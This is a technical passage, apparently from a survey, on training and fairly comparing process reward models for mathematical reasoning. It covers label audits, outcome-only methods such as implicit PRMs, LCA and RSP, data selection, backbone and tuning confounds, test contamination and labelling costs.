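*PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for systems that search documents before answering, reports 84% agreement between people and a QwQ-32B judge on the steps of 50 solutions. If both had passed 90% of the steps, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.11. The paper also reports a second audit with a stronger model, in which kappa was 0.82 for steps that state an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. It attributes the last figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds useful information, and notes that reasoning steps make up only 10% of the audit. A similar result would matter much more in mathematics, where nearly every step is a reasoning step.

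The audit should report separately how often the labels mark a sound step as wrong and how often they mark a wrong step as sound. Ding and colleagues do this by comparing where the completer and the human experts place the first error. The completer usually places the error too early because it failed on a problem it seldom solves, and too late because it recovered from a mistake. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the late placements are concentrated on problems the model usually solves, while for a Llama model of similar size they are spread more evenly.

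A sample of labels from one completer therefore says little about the labels from another, and a larger completer isn't necessarily a better one. Xie and colleagues had seven models finish the same solutions:

| Completer | Step agreement, hard labels | After correction by a 14-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 70.6% |
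| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 67.2% |

The smallest instruction-tuned mathematics model produced better labels than a general model about twenty times its size. The correction helped every completer but changed their ranking, moving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from joint last to first. An audit should therefore cover the whole annotation pipeline in its final form, including any correction or filter.

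A purely random sample may contain few of the labels most likely to be wrong. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the number of successful completions as a binomial variable and shows that, among steps marked correct, those with the fewest successes have the noisiest labels. Steps with one or two successes in eight deserve extra attention, and so do steps with none on problems that the completer seldom solves. If the auditors oversample these steps, they have to reweight the results to the original proportions before reporting an overall error rate.

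The people who mark the sample shouldn't see the automatic labels. In the audit of labels for software tests, the researchers inspected 450 existing labels and corrected 46 (10.2%). People who start from a plausible label may accept it too easily, so the true error rate is probably higher. Having two people mark part of the sample independently also shows how much disagreement is normal, which limits how much agreement can be expected from any automatic labeller.

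An audit of 200 solutions can estimate an error rate near 50% to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to reject a poor completer but not to choose between two similar ones. The final test also has to exclude the audited solutions. Ding and colleagues chose their cut-offs for reliable problems from the label noise on ProcessBench and then tested their PRMs on the same benchmark, so their settings may suit those 3,400 solutions slightly better than new ones. A separate set of human-marked solutions would have avoided this.

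## Comparing models that score steps without step labels

Step labels can come from annotators, completers or judges, but a model can learn to score steps without them, as the token-by-token verifier from Cobbe and colleagues did. The fact that a model outputs step scores therefore doesn't show that it was trained on step labels.

A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels and an ORM trained on final answers both rely on the same reference answers, although the PRM also uses sampled completions and a different training target. Comparing a PRM with an ORM may therefore not be a comparison of two kinds of supervision. To find out whether step labels help, a researcher has to train the same step-scoring model twice on the same solutions, once with step labels and once without.

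### Step scores from a ratio of two models

Yuan, Li and colleagues introduced the implicit PRM in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It needs two language models that start out identical. Training changes the first, $\pi$, while the second, $\pi_0$, stays fixed. Let $x$ be a problem with its full solution, $s_t$ the text of step $t$, and $x_{1:t}$ the problem with the first $t$ steps. The reward compares how likely the two models are to write the solution:

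$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi(s_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{\pi_0(s_t\mid x_{1:t-1})},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The second form follows because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the parts. Training applies the usual ORM loss to $\sigma(r(x))$, so the labels refer only to whole solutions. Afterwards, each term of the sum is a score for one step, and the partial sum $q_t$ of the first $t$ terms is a score for the solution so far.

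The partial sums have a definite meaning, whatever the outcome labels were:

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\,\middle|\,x_{1:t}\right].$$

The expectation is over the ways $\pi_0$ might finish the solution. The formula holds because $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)$. Averaging the part of that ratio for the remaining steps gives the total probability of all endings under $\pi$, which is 1. This leaves only the ratio for the first $t$ steps, and its scaled logarithm is $q_t$.

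An implicit PRM therefore predicts the score of the finished solution, much as a value model does. Suppose that after training, $\pi$ writes as $\pi_0$ would, except that it never ends with a wrong answer. If $v_t$ is the chance that $\pi_0$ finishes correctly from the first $t$ steps, then by Bayes' rule step $t$ scores $\beta\log(v_t/v_{t-1})$. If $\pi_0$ solves the bakery problem seven times in eight, the first two steps score 0 because they leave that chance unchanged. The faulty division cuts the chance from 7/8 to 1/8, so it scores −0.10 when $\beta$ is 0.05. Apart from the factor $\beta$, the score is the logarithm of the ratio that Xiong and colleagues use to label steps, but the implicit PRM estimates it without sampling completions.

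Real training only approximates this ideal. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that a sum spreads credit evenly. The label of 0 on the bakery solution pushes all five terms down equally, so the credit-assignment problem remains. (This is a different Jia from the one cited for the theorem on outcome supervision.)

### Letting the model decide which step to blame

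Jia and colleagues propose an alternative, learnable credit assignment (LCA), which treats a solution as correct only if all its steps are correct. Their model predicts the probability $p_t$ that the first $t$ steps contain an error. The largest of these probabilities should then be the prediction for the whole solution, which training can compare with the outcome label.

A step-scoring model trained directly on outcome labels soon turned into an outcome reward model (ORM). The last prefix contains the whole solution, so a model can fit every outcome label by judging that prefix alone. On flawed solutions, the trained model's predictions stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply.

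LCA instead takes a weighted average in which more suspicious steps count for more:

$$\hat p=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how uneven the weights are. A value near zero gives the maximum, and a very large value gives the plain average. Every step keeps some weight, so the early ones always contribute.

Jia and colleagues prove that if the temperature $\alpha$ is small enough, the true step labels are the unique minimum of the expected loss. The proof assumes that no sound step appears in flawed solutions overwhelmingly more often than in correct ones. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the minimum, and the main experiments use a temperature of 1.0, which may be too high for the theorem to apply. If only the last step of a five-step solution is wrong, a model that locates every error perfectly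 gives the steps error probabilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1.0, the weighted average of these is 0.40, although the solution is certainly wrong. The model could reduce its loss by raising the error probabilities of the sound steps. At a temperature of 0.2, the average is 0.97, so raising them would barely reduce the loss.

The main experiment used the 445,000 solutions that Wang and colleagues released, without their Monte Carlo step labels. The comparison includes PQM, a method from Li and Li's *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2025) that learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error is. The table gives average first-error F1 on ProcessBench for the models trained on these solutions.

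| Method | Training signal | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | Final answers | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Implicit PRM | Final answers | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| PQM | Monte Carlo labels | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Ordinary PRM | Monte Carlo labels | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| Ordinary PRM, with the corrections from *SCAN* | Corrected Monte Carlo labels | 25.9 | 29.1 |

LCA and the ordinary PRM use the same solutions and backbones, so their training signals can be compared fairly. LCA beat the PRM by 15.8 points on the smaller backbone and 12.4 on the larger, so the Monte Carlo labels gave no advantage over training directly on the final answers. But those labels were noisy and came from an old completer, so the result is little evidence about good step labels.

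Tuning also favoured LCA. Jia and colleagues chose its temperature on the MATH part of ProcessBench, and used the same part to choose cut-offs for PQM and the implicit PRM. They did not tune the ordinary PRM's cut-off, although it seems to have needed tuning. On OlympiadBench, the ordinary PRM with the larger backbone passed 93.8% of sound solutions but found the first error in only 6.8% of flawed ones. A stricter cut-off would probably have raised its F1. Without the MATH part, LCA's lead over PQM on the larger backbone shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0, and PQM is ahead on the two hardest parts.

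The implicit PRM beat the ordinary PRM at finding errors, but the order reverses when the same models with the larger backbone select solutions. Averaged over three generators and three pool sizes on 500 MATH problems, best-of-N accuracy was 55.2% for LCA, 53.8% for the ordinary PRM and 49.6% for the implicit PRM, which fell below majority voting at 50.2%. The implicit PRM's low result may be partly because Jia and colleagues ranked solutions by its lowest step score, whereas it was trained to fit the sum of the step scores.

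All these differences are small compared with the effect of the training solutions. With the same 7-billion-parameter backbone, Ding and colleagues' method scored 56.8 on their own data but 29.1 here. A score for LCA on one dataset therefore isn't comparable with a published score for a step-labelled PRM on another.

### Putting the step labels back

Jia and colleagues ran a better test of step labels on 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of which contained errors. They labelled a solution correct if the annotators had found no error in it, and trained LCA using only these solution-level labels. The baseline was trained on the same solutions with their step labels. Both models started from Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model. LCA reached a first-error F1 of 64.3, which they describe as closely matching the step-labelled model.

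This comparison uses the same-labeller design but replaces the usual ORM with a better outcome-trained model. The near-match supports the view that the training method, rather than a lack of information in the outcome labels, causes much of the gap between the two kinds of supervision. However, the result slightly overstates LCA's performance, because 0.2 was the best of several temperatures on ProcessBench itself.

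A second test avoids that problem by choosing the temperature on separate data. It uses about 67,000 training solutions from the *VersaPRM* project, which cover fourteen subjects, including law and psychology. On held-out solutions, the model trained with step labels scored 49.5, compared with 46.0 for LCA, which was trained without them.

Both tests derive the outcome label from the step marks, so a lucky solution never counts as correct. To imitate the errors of a final-answer check, Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the correct PRM800K solutions with flawed ones and kept the label "correct". F1 fell from 64.3 to between 62.0 and 62.8, with no steady decline as the share grew. This is reassuring for school mathematics, but less so for Olympiad problems, where lucky solutions are far more common.

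### Carrying the outcome back through the steps

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* belongs here with a qualification, because its main model uses human step labels as well as outcomes. Reasoning state propagation (RSP) tracks the probability $g_t$ that the reasoning after step $t$ contains no unresolved error. For each step, the model predicts a break probability $b_t$, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability $d_t$, that it corrects an earlier mistake. Starting from $g_0=1$,

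$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-b_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\,d_t.$$

Suppose the break probabilities in the bakery solution are 0.05, 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and every repair probability is 0.02. The scores are then 0.95, 0.90, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12, so the third step is the first to fall below 0.5. Step labels train the score at each labelled step. An outcome label trains the last score, and the correction passes back through the chain to earlier steps. With no repairs, the last score is the product of $1-b_t$ over all steps, which is a smooth version of the rule that one bad step makes a solution wrong.

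The paper's own tests, all with Qwen3-4B, separate the effects of data and method fairly well. OVM is the outcome-trained value model from Yu and colleagues. The jointly trained PRM is an ordinary PRM that is also trained to match the outcome label at its last step.

| Model | Step labels | Outcome labels | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | Yes | No | 56.6 |
| RSP | Yes | No | 58.3 |
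| OVM | No | Yes | 37.6 |
| RSP | No | Yes | 56.2 |
| Jointly trained PRM | Yes | Yes | 61.5 |
| RSP, outcome correction blocked at earlier steps | Yes | Yes | 61.8 |
| RSP | Yes | Yes | 65.8 |

RSP beats the ordinary PRM by 9.2 points. Adding outcome-labelled data accounts for 4.9 of them, since the jointly trained PRM gains that much without RSP, and the method adds the other 4.3.

The outcome-only version of RSP scores nearly as well as the ordinary PRM, but this doesn't show that step labels are dispensable, because the two models learned from different solutions. The step labels cover a fifth of PRM800K, while the outcome labels come from AceMath-RM, a separate collection whose developers ranked and filtered the solutions with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. That filter removes many solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, so the outcome labels partly reflect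 the large model's judgement. OVM scores poorly partly because value is defined differently from correctness, so a sound step in a hard problem can have a value below 0.5.

The paper also measures how strongly each score depends on the previous one. This factor, $1-b_t-d_t$, has a median of 0.09 in the trained model. At that value, a score's influence falls below a thousandth after three steps, so an outcome label mostly corrects the last few steps. Yet blocking this influence during training lowered F1 by 4.0 points. The links may have been stronger earlier in training, or the minority of steps with strong links may account for most of the effect.

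### Training without reference answers

Methods described as label-free don't all avoid the same labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) that many still need reference answers. One of these is *FreePRM* (2025), which infers process labels instead of using true ones and uses a buffering probability to limit the effect of noise in them. Their own method, uPRM, uses neither step labels nor reference answers.

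The signal comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. Gadetsky and colleagues show it a solution with a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that it gives to each sign. For a candidate first error at step $j$, the score is

$$S(j)=\log p^-_j+\sum_{t<j}\log p^+_t,$$

and if there is no error, the sum of $\log p^+_t$ runs over all the steps. Suppose the model gives plus signs to the first two bakery steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a minus sign to the third with probability 0.6. Step 3 then gets log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6), or log 0.43, while step 2 gets only log(0.9 × 0.2), or log 0.18.

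Scoring solutions separately gives weak results, so Gadetsky and colleagues put about thirteen in a row, each with its proposed signs, and score them together, so that earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM, built from the same model, to propose error positions with a high joint score. The joint score can also be high when the PRM proposes an error in the first step of every solution, or no errors at all, so they apply a penalty if more than about three quarters of a batch falls into these two patterns.

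The training solutions come from PRM800K, without their labels. uPRM reached an average first-error F1 of 48.4 over the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the model scoring each solution on its own. The gain can't come from a stronger teacher, because the judge and the backbone are the same model.

uPRM still receives supervision in other ways. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct learned to recognise sound mathematics from its earlier training, although Gadetsky and colleagues state that its post-training included no step-level correctness labels. Its instructions also define an error and require it to treat every step after the first error as wrong. Lightman and colleagues chose the solutions in PRM800K using a PRM trained on human step labels, so uPRM also benefits indirectly from those labels.

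Gadetsky and colleagues trained the right control, a PRM with the same data and setup but with the human labels restored. When each model selected from eight solutions, the average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.1% for uPRM and 60.0% for the control. This tie is weak evidence that human labels add nothing, because all ten evaluators in the test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. They include the PRM from Wang and colleagues and the final PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose first-error F1 scores are more than 40 points apart, so PRMs can score about the same on this test even when they differ greatly at locating errors. Gadetsky and colleagues accept that uPRM may trail the best supervised PRMs at locating errors.

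*ScalePRM* also uses no reference answers, but it does train on step labels. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution sixteen times. Each step's label was the majority vote of the sixteen checks. For each solution, the training example is a written check chosen at random from those that match the vote on every step. This is judge labelling with more computation, so the relevant comparison is with other ways of using the judge.

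| Labels from Qwen3-32B | F1, verdicts only | F1, rationales and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Check with the reference answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Sixteen checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The solutions and the backbone are the same in each row. *ScalePRM* attributes the lower score of the reference-guided labels to anchoring, meaning that a judge who knows the answer passes faulty steps in solutions that reach it. Anchoring may happen, but labels made with the reference answer still scored 2.5 and 3.4 points higher than labels from a single check without it. The vote scored higher because it used more checks, since the reference-guided labels appear to come from one check per solution. Running sixteen checks with the reference answer would show whether it still helps when the computation is equal.

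The authors also marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with a single check on 76% of steps and with the vote on 89%. If mistakes across the sixteen checks had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Some of the shortfall may be human error, but much of it probably comes from mistakes the judge repeats on every attempt, which more voting won't remove.

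To test whether the method depends on a stronger judge, the paper repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in every role. F1 was 61.8 with one check and 65.1 with the vote, far above uPRM's 48.4, although both methods use the same 14-billion-parameter model and no reference answer. Written checking could explain much of the difference, since uPRM's signal comes from the probability of a single sign. But the training solutions and the form of the evaluator also differ, so a joint experiment would be needed to confirm this guess.

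### A control for each method

| Method | Closest existing comparison | Better control |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | Ordinary PRM with Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions | Keep the ratio of two models, and train its partial sums on human step labels |
| LCA | Step-labelled PRM on the same PRM800K solutions | Add a third run with labels from a final-answer check |
| RSP | Jointly trained PRM on the same mixture of data | Take the outcome data from the unused 80% of PRM800K, and restore its step labels in one run |
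| uPRM | The same PRM with human labels, tested by selection | Compare the two on first-error F1 |
| ScalePRM | Labels from the same judge with the reference answer in view | Give both sides sixteen checks, and have people label a shared subset of the solutions |

Each of these controls needs little new human labelling, because PRM800K already has step labels that a researcher can hide or restore. The implicit PRM and LCA also need a rule for tuning. The best temperature for LCA was 1.0, 0.2 or 0.03, depending on the data and backbone, and Jia and colleagues explain that outcome labels alone can't identify it. They chose 1.0 using 1,000 solutions in which experts had marked the errors. A method tuned this way still needs step labels, even though it trains without them. A fair comparison therefore lets the step-labelled baseline use the same marked solutions to choose its cut-off, and keeps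 all of them out of the final test.

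## Matching data selection, starting model and cost

The controls that hide or restore labels in PRM800K all reuse the solutions Lightman and colleagues collected, which are not a random sample. An evaluator trained on well-chosen solutions can beat one trained on random solutions even if its labels are no better. It can also do better because it had a stronger starting model, more tuning, test problems in its training data or a larger labelling budget.

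### Convincing wrong solutions

Lightman and colleagues collected about 95% of their labels in ten rounds. In each round they sampled many solutions per problem, scored them with their best PRM so far, and gave annotators the highest-scoring solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far. A high-scoring solution with a wrong answer must contain a mistake that the PRM missed, so labelling it is likely to improve the PRM. For example, a PRM probably already gives 6 × 15 = 80 a low score, but it might give a high score to a bakery solution that adds the stall fee instead of subtracting it.

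In the short phase before these rounds, 85.1% of the solutions ended in the correct answer, compared with only 13.2% in the ten rounds and 14.2% in the whole dataset. This imbalance hurts an ORM much more than a PRM. Nearly three quarters of the steps are still correct, so the PRM gets plenty of positive labels, but only one label in seven would be positive for an ORM trained on the same solutions. The selection also depends on a final-answer check, so the PRM benefits from outcome labels even though its loss never uses them.

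In small-scale experiments, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this strategy was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting solutions at random. They trained a selector PRM on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. They filled 80% of each training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, and the other 20% with the highest-scoring of the rest. The large PRM then labelled the selected solutions.

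If the same factor applied to PRM800K, its 75,000 solutions would be equivalent to about 195,000 random ones, and the ORM's tenfold advantage in data would shrink to about fourfold. But the factor may not apply, because the small experiment included more solutions with correct answers and did not retrain the selector between rounds. When Lightman and colleagues tried retraining it, the process became unstable and the resulting PRMs were no better. The gain also seemed to weaken at 200 solutions per problem, perhaps because choosing 200 out of 1,000 is less selective.

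Selection can create a gap between two evaluators even if the labels make no difference. Suppose that accuracy rises by 3 points for every tenfold increase in data. A PRM trained on selected solutions would then beat an equally good ORM trained on the same number of random ones by

$$3 \times \log_{10} 2.6 \approx 1.2 \text{ points}.$$

Solutions can be selected for labelling without reference answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, selected those on which the PRM's own predictions were uncertain. Their PRM has several output heads on one backbone, each giving its own score. A solution goes to a judge model for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is less than 95% confident or the heads' scores differ by more than a small amount. With a pool of 100,000 solutions and half the labelling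 budget, the PRM reached a first-error F1 of 67.3, about the same as when trained on the whole pool. Random selection scored 3.3 points lower at the same budget.

That 3.3-point gap may be slightly too large. Duan and colleagues took the random-selection scores from partway through the run on the full pool instead of training separate models on random subsets. Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and a model taken from partway through misses that stage.

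To detect a difference in selection, a reader needs to know how each training set was sampled, what share of its solutions reach the correct answer, and how many candidates its developers rejected. The simplest remedy is to train both evaluators on randomly drawn solutions. Training both on the same selected solutions is not entirely fair if a PRM selected them, because the PRM picks solutions that fool PRMs, and an ORM may have different weaknesses.

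Four training runs, with an ORM and a PRM each trained on random and on selected solutions, can separate the effect of the labels from the effect of selection. Suppose the ORM reaches 50% accuracy with random solutions and 49% with selected ones, while the PRM reaches 54% and 57%. The PRM trained on selected solutions then leads the ORM trained on random ones by 7 points. Switching from ORM to PRM labels on random solutions adds 4 points, and then switching the PRM to selected solutions adds 3.

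### The same data on different backbones

Two PRMs in the tables from Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba were trained on the Monte Carlo data that Wang and colleagues released. Wang and colleagues built one of them from Mistral-7B. The other starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a newer model specialised in mathematics.

| Part of ProcessBench | First-error F1, Mistral-7B | First-error F1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
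|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.9 | 62.5 |
| MATH | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 23.8 | 7.7 |
| Average | 31.5 | 28.9 |

The PRM with the newer backbone, Qwen, has the lower average. It is well ahead of the Mistral model on GSM8K but trails by more on the two hardest parts, where it rarely reports an error. On Omni-MATH it passed 95.0% of sound solutions and found the first error in 4.0% of flawed ones, compared with 73.0% and 14.2% for the Mistral model. The two PRMs may therefore differ mostly in how high they tend to score steps, which a different cut-off could partly correct. Their best-of-8 selection results are almost equal, at 64.2% for the Mistral model and 64.3% for the Qwen one. Separate teams trained the two PRMs with separate code, so the backbone is not the only difference.

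In a cleaner test, Pisano and Navigli (2026, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*) trained two backbones on PRM800K with the same loss. The average first-error F1 was 60.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 46.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. This 13.7-point gap is more than twice the 6.4-point gap between judge labels and Monte Carlo labels on the Qwen data. Anyone who changed both the labels and the backbone could easily mistake one effect for the other.

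The better backbone also depends on the test. On MR-Ben, a benchmark of reasoning errors in several subjects, Qwen's lead outside mathematics was only 1.7 points. Pisano and Navigli then added about a million steps from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, in which a program can grade every move. With this extra data, Llama led outside mathematics, 35.7 to 33.5. Running the same comparison of labels on two unrelated backbones would show whether the result depends on the backbone.

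The loss matters as well. The Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K has an F1 of 56.5, while Pisano and Navigli reached 60.6 with the same backbone and dataset. They credit the difference to predicting a number for each step instead of sorting steps into two classes. But they also kept the annotators' neutral label separate, whereas the earlier model counted neutral steps as good. One change or the other made their PRM much stricter. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 49.7% of flawed solutions, up from 29.8% for the Qwen team's PRM, but it passed only 57.3% of sound solutions, down from 86.1%.

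In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained PRMs from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy rose quickly with size among the smaller models and more slowly among the larger ones. During training, accuracy hardly changed at first, then jumped, then improved gradually. If two evaluators train for the same number of steps, one may have made the jump and the other may not. It is better to train each one until its score on held-out problems stops improving, and to report both training curves. The two should also start from the same parameters, which rules out initialising the PRM from the ORM.

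### Equal tuning effort

Tuning can favour one evaluator even if both have the same data and backbone. Lightman and colleagues tried a range of training settings for the PRM on about the first tenth of PRM800K, and compared four ways of turning its step scores into a solution score. They largely followed the method of Cobbe and colleagues for the ORM. They say the ORM's performance was not sensitive to most settings, so extra tuning might not have helped it much. Readers can't check this without the results of each trial.

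Duan and colleagues tried twelve pairs of thresholds for their selection method and highlighted the best one, while random selection had no thresholds to tune. If the settings made no difference and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of twelve would still be about 1.6 points above the average. Most of the twelve settings beat random selection, so chance can't explain the whole result, but the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

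The labelling rule in *GenPRM* raises the same problem. It uses the same ratio of success rates as one of the rules in *STEPWISER*. With thresholds of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, first-error F1 on ProcessBench was 73.5, 73.5, 75.2 and 72.3. Hard labels, which have no threshold to tune, scored 73.2. The best threshold is 2.0 points ahead of hard labels, but the average of the four is only 0.4 points ahead.

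Each evaluator should get the same number of trials, on the same held-out problems, and the paper should state that number.

### Keeping test problems out of training

Lightman and colleagues added 4,500 MATH test problems to PRM800K to avoid overfitting to the 7,500 training problems. This was safe in their own experiments, which used only the remaining 500 test problems for testing, but many later tests use those 4,500 problems. The MATH part of ProcessBench, for example, consists of solutions to MATH test problems.

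An evaluator could then score well by memorising answers. If the bakery problem were in both sets, a PRM trained on a fully correct solution ending in 25 could reject one ending in 31 without checking the division. This would help most in best-of-N selection, where recognising the right answer is enough. In a first-error test, the memorised answer would show that the solution was wrong, but the PRM would still have to find the first wrong step.

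PRMBench compares a PRM's step scores with reference labels in nine categories, including redundancy and consistency. It overlaps more directly with the training data of models trained on PRM800K because it is built from that dataset, so removing the MATH test problems from the training data doesn't eliminate the overlap. Pisano and Navigli removed those problems before testing on ProcessBench, and left every model trained on PRM800K out of their PRMBench results.

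| Test | Evaluators to exclude |
|---|---|
| Full MATH test set | Any trained on PRM800K, unless its developers removed the MATH test problems first |
| The 500 MATH problems held out from PRM800K | Any trained on these 500 problems from another source |
| ProcessBench, MATH part | Any trained on PRM800K with the MATH test problems left in |
| PRMBench | Any trained on PRM800K, with or without the MATH test problems |

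The last exclusion should also cover evaluators trained on PRM800K's solutions without its labels, such as uPRM, because they were exposed to the same text. It is less clear whether to exclude evaluators whose labels came from a PRM trained on PRM800K, since they may never have been trained on the solutions themselves, so it is better to report their PRMBench scores separately. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* uses PRM800K for both training and testing, which is safe only if no problem appears in both sets.

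A backbone's pretraining data can include test problems. Lightman and colleagues searched their mathematical training text for passages that matched the MATH test set, but they note that such searches miss reworded problems posted online. They expect any contamination to affect all their methods similarly. That expectation is reasonable when both evaluators start from the same backbone, but much less so when one starts from a general model and the other from a model trained on large amounts of mathematics.

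Comparing an evaluator's lead on problems it has seen with its lead on new ones can reveal leakage. If a PRM leads another evaluator by 8 points on problems in its training data and by 4 points on new problems of similar difficulty, up to half of the first lead may come from having seen the problems. Neither evaluator can have trained on the new problems, so recent exams are a good source.

### What it means for two datasets to cost the same

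Two training sets can match in the number of solutions, the number of labels, the hours annotators spent, the tokens (words or parts of words) models generated or the money spent. Comparisons can give very different results depending on which of these they match. Matching solutions shows which labels are more informative about the same text. Matching money is better for someone deciding what to buy. Annotator hours matter when qualified people are scarce, and tokens are a rough measure of computation.

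Suppose a team has 1,000 solutions, each with eight steps of 50 tokens. An annotator takes 30 seconds per step and earns 15 pounds an hour. The judge writes 1,000 tokens per solution. The small model that writes the solutions and completions costs 0.50 pounds per million tokens, and the judge costs 5 pounds per million. These figures are invented, and the totals include the cost of sampling the solutions.

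| Source of labels | Labelling work | Annotator hours | Tokens generated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | 1,000 checks | 0 | 0.4 million | £0.20 |
| People | Up to 8,000 step marks | Up to 67 | 0.4 million | Up to £1,000 |
| Judge | 1,000 calls | 0 | 1.4 million | £5.20 |
| Monte Carlo, eight completions per step | 64,000 completions | 0 | 11.6 million | £5.80 |

The human figures are upper limits because annotators stop at the first error. Completions get shorter towards the end of a solution, and the 8,000 from the last step add no text, so a team could skip them. Monte Carlo labelling uses eight times as many tokens as judge labelling but costs only 12% more, because the judge is a larger model. If the judge wrote 5,000 tokens per solution, as a reasoning model might, judge labelling would cost about four times as much as Monte Carlo labelling.

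Suppose that 1,000 solutions give accuracies of 50% with final-answer labels, 60% with human labels, 57% with judge labels and 54% with Monte Carlo labels, and that every tenfold increase in solutions adds 3 percentage points. For the table, also suppose that the annotators mark all eight steps.

| Source of labels | Equal solutions (1,000) | Equal tokens (11.6 million) | Equal money (£1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
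| Final-answer check | 50.0% | 54.4% | 61.1% |
| People | 60.0% | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| Judge | 57.0% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| Monte Carlo | 54.0% | 54.0% | 60.7% |

Human labels do best with equal solutions. They also do best with equal tokens, because token counts leave out the annotators' time. With equal money, the judge does best and human labels do worst. The ORM trained on final answers is 4 points behind the Monte Carlo PRM with equal solutions, but slightly ahead with equal tokens or equal money.

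Real accuracy doesn't rise by the same amount for ever. Noisy labels may stop helping long before accurate ones do, so scores at a single dataset size can't settle a question about budgets. A learning curve, which plots the score against the amount of training data, shows where one source overtakes another. If $f(n)$ is the score after training on $n$ solutions and each solution costs $c$ to sample and label, the score for a budget $B$ is

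$$f(B/c), \qquad\text{with}\qquad \log B = \log n + \log c.$$

Changing the unit of cost on a logarithmic axis moves each curve sideways without changing its shape. If a paper plots its curves against the number of solutions and reports the resources each solution used, readers can apply their own prices. Fixed costs, such as the cost of screening annotators, need separate treatment because they matter most for small datasets.

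The experiment by Duan and colleagues illustrates why a curve of accuracy against labeling budget is more informative than a single point. At half the budget, their method led random selection by 3.3 points. With 62.5% of the budget, it finished at 68.0, less than a point above the model trained on the full pool. The method therefore improves accuracy much more for someone with half the budget than for someone who can afford to label everything.

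### When published budgets use different units

Datasets with the same number of examples may still differ in size if their examples are counted in different units. Chen and colleagues compared three datasets by drawing 400,000 examples from each, to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. They give the original sizes as 800,000 for PRM800K, which is the number of step labels, and 445,000 for the data from Wang and colleagues, which is the number of solutions. If they sampled in these units, the 400,000 examples from PRM800K cover only about 37,500 solutions, less than a tenth of the 400,000 drawn from the other dataset.

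Tokens can mislead too. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label a step by how much it changes a language model's belief in the correct answer. Write $q$ for the problem, $s$ for the step, $A$ for the correct answer and $\tilde A_1,\dots,\tilde A_M$ for $M$ wrong ones. The step's reward is

$$\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}.$$

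A good step makes the correct answer more likely relative to the wrong ones. This can be computed from the model's probabilities on existing text, without sampling completions. Lee and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested fourteen subject areas) labelled the same 80,000 solutions with this method and with Monte Carlo labelling, then trained the same backbone on each set of labels. First-error F1 was 34.6 with this method's labels and 27.7 with the Monte Carlo labels.

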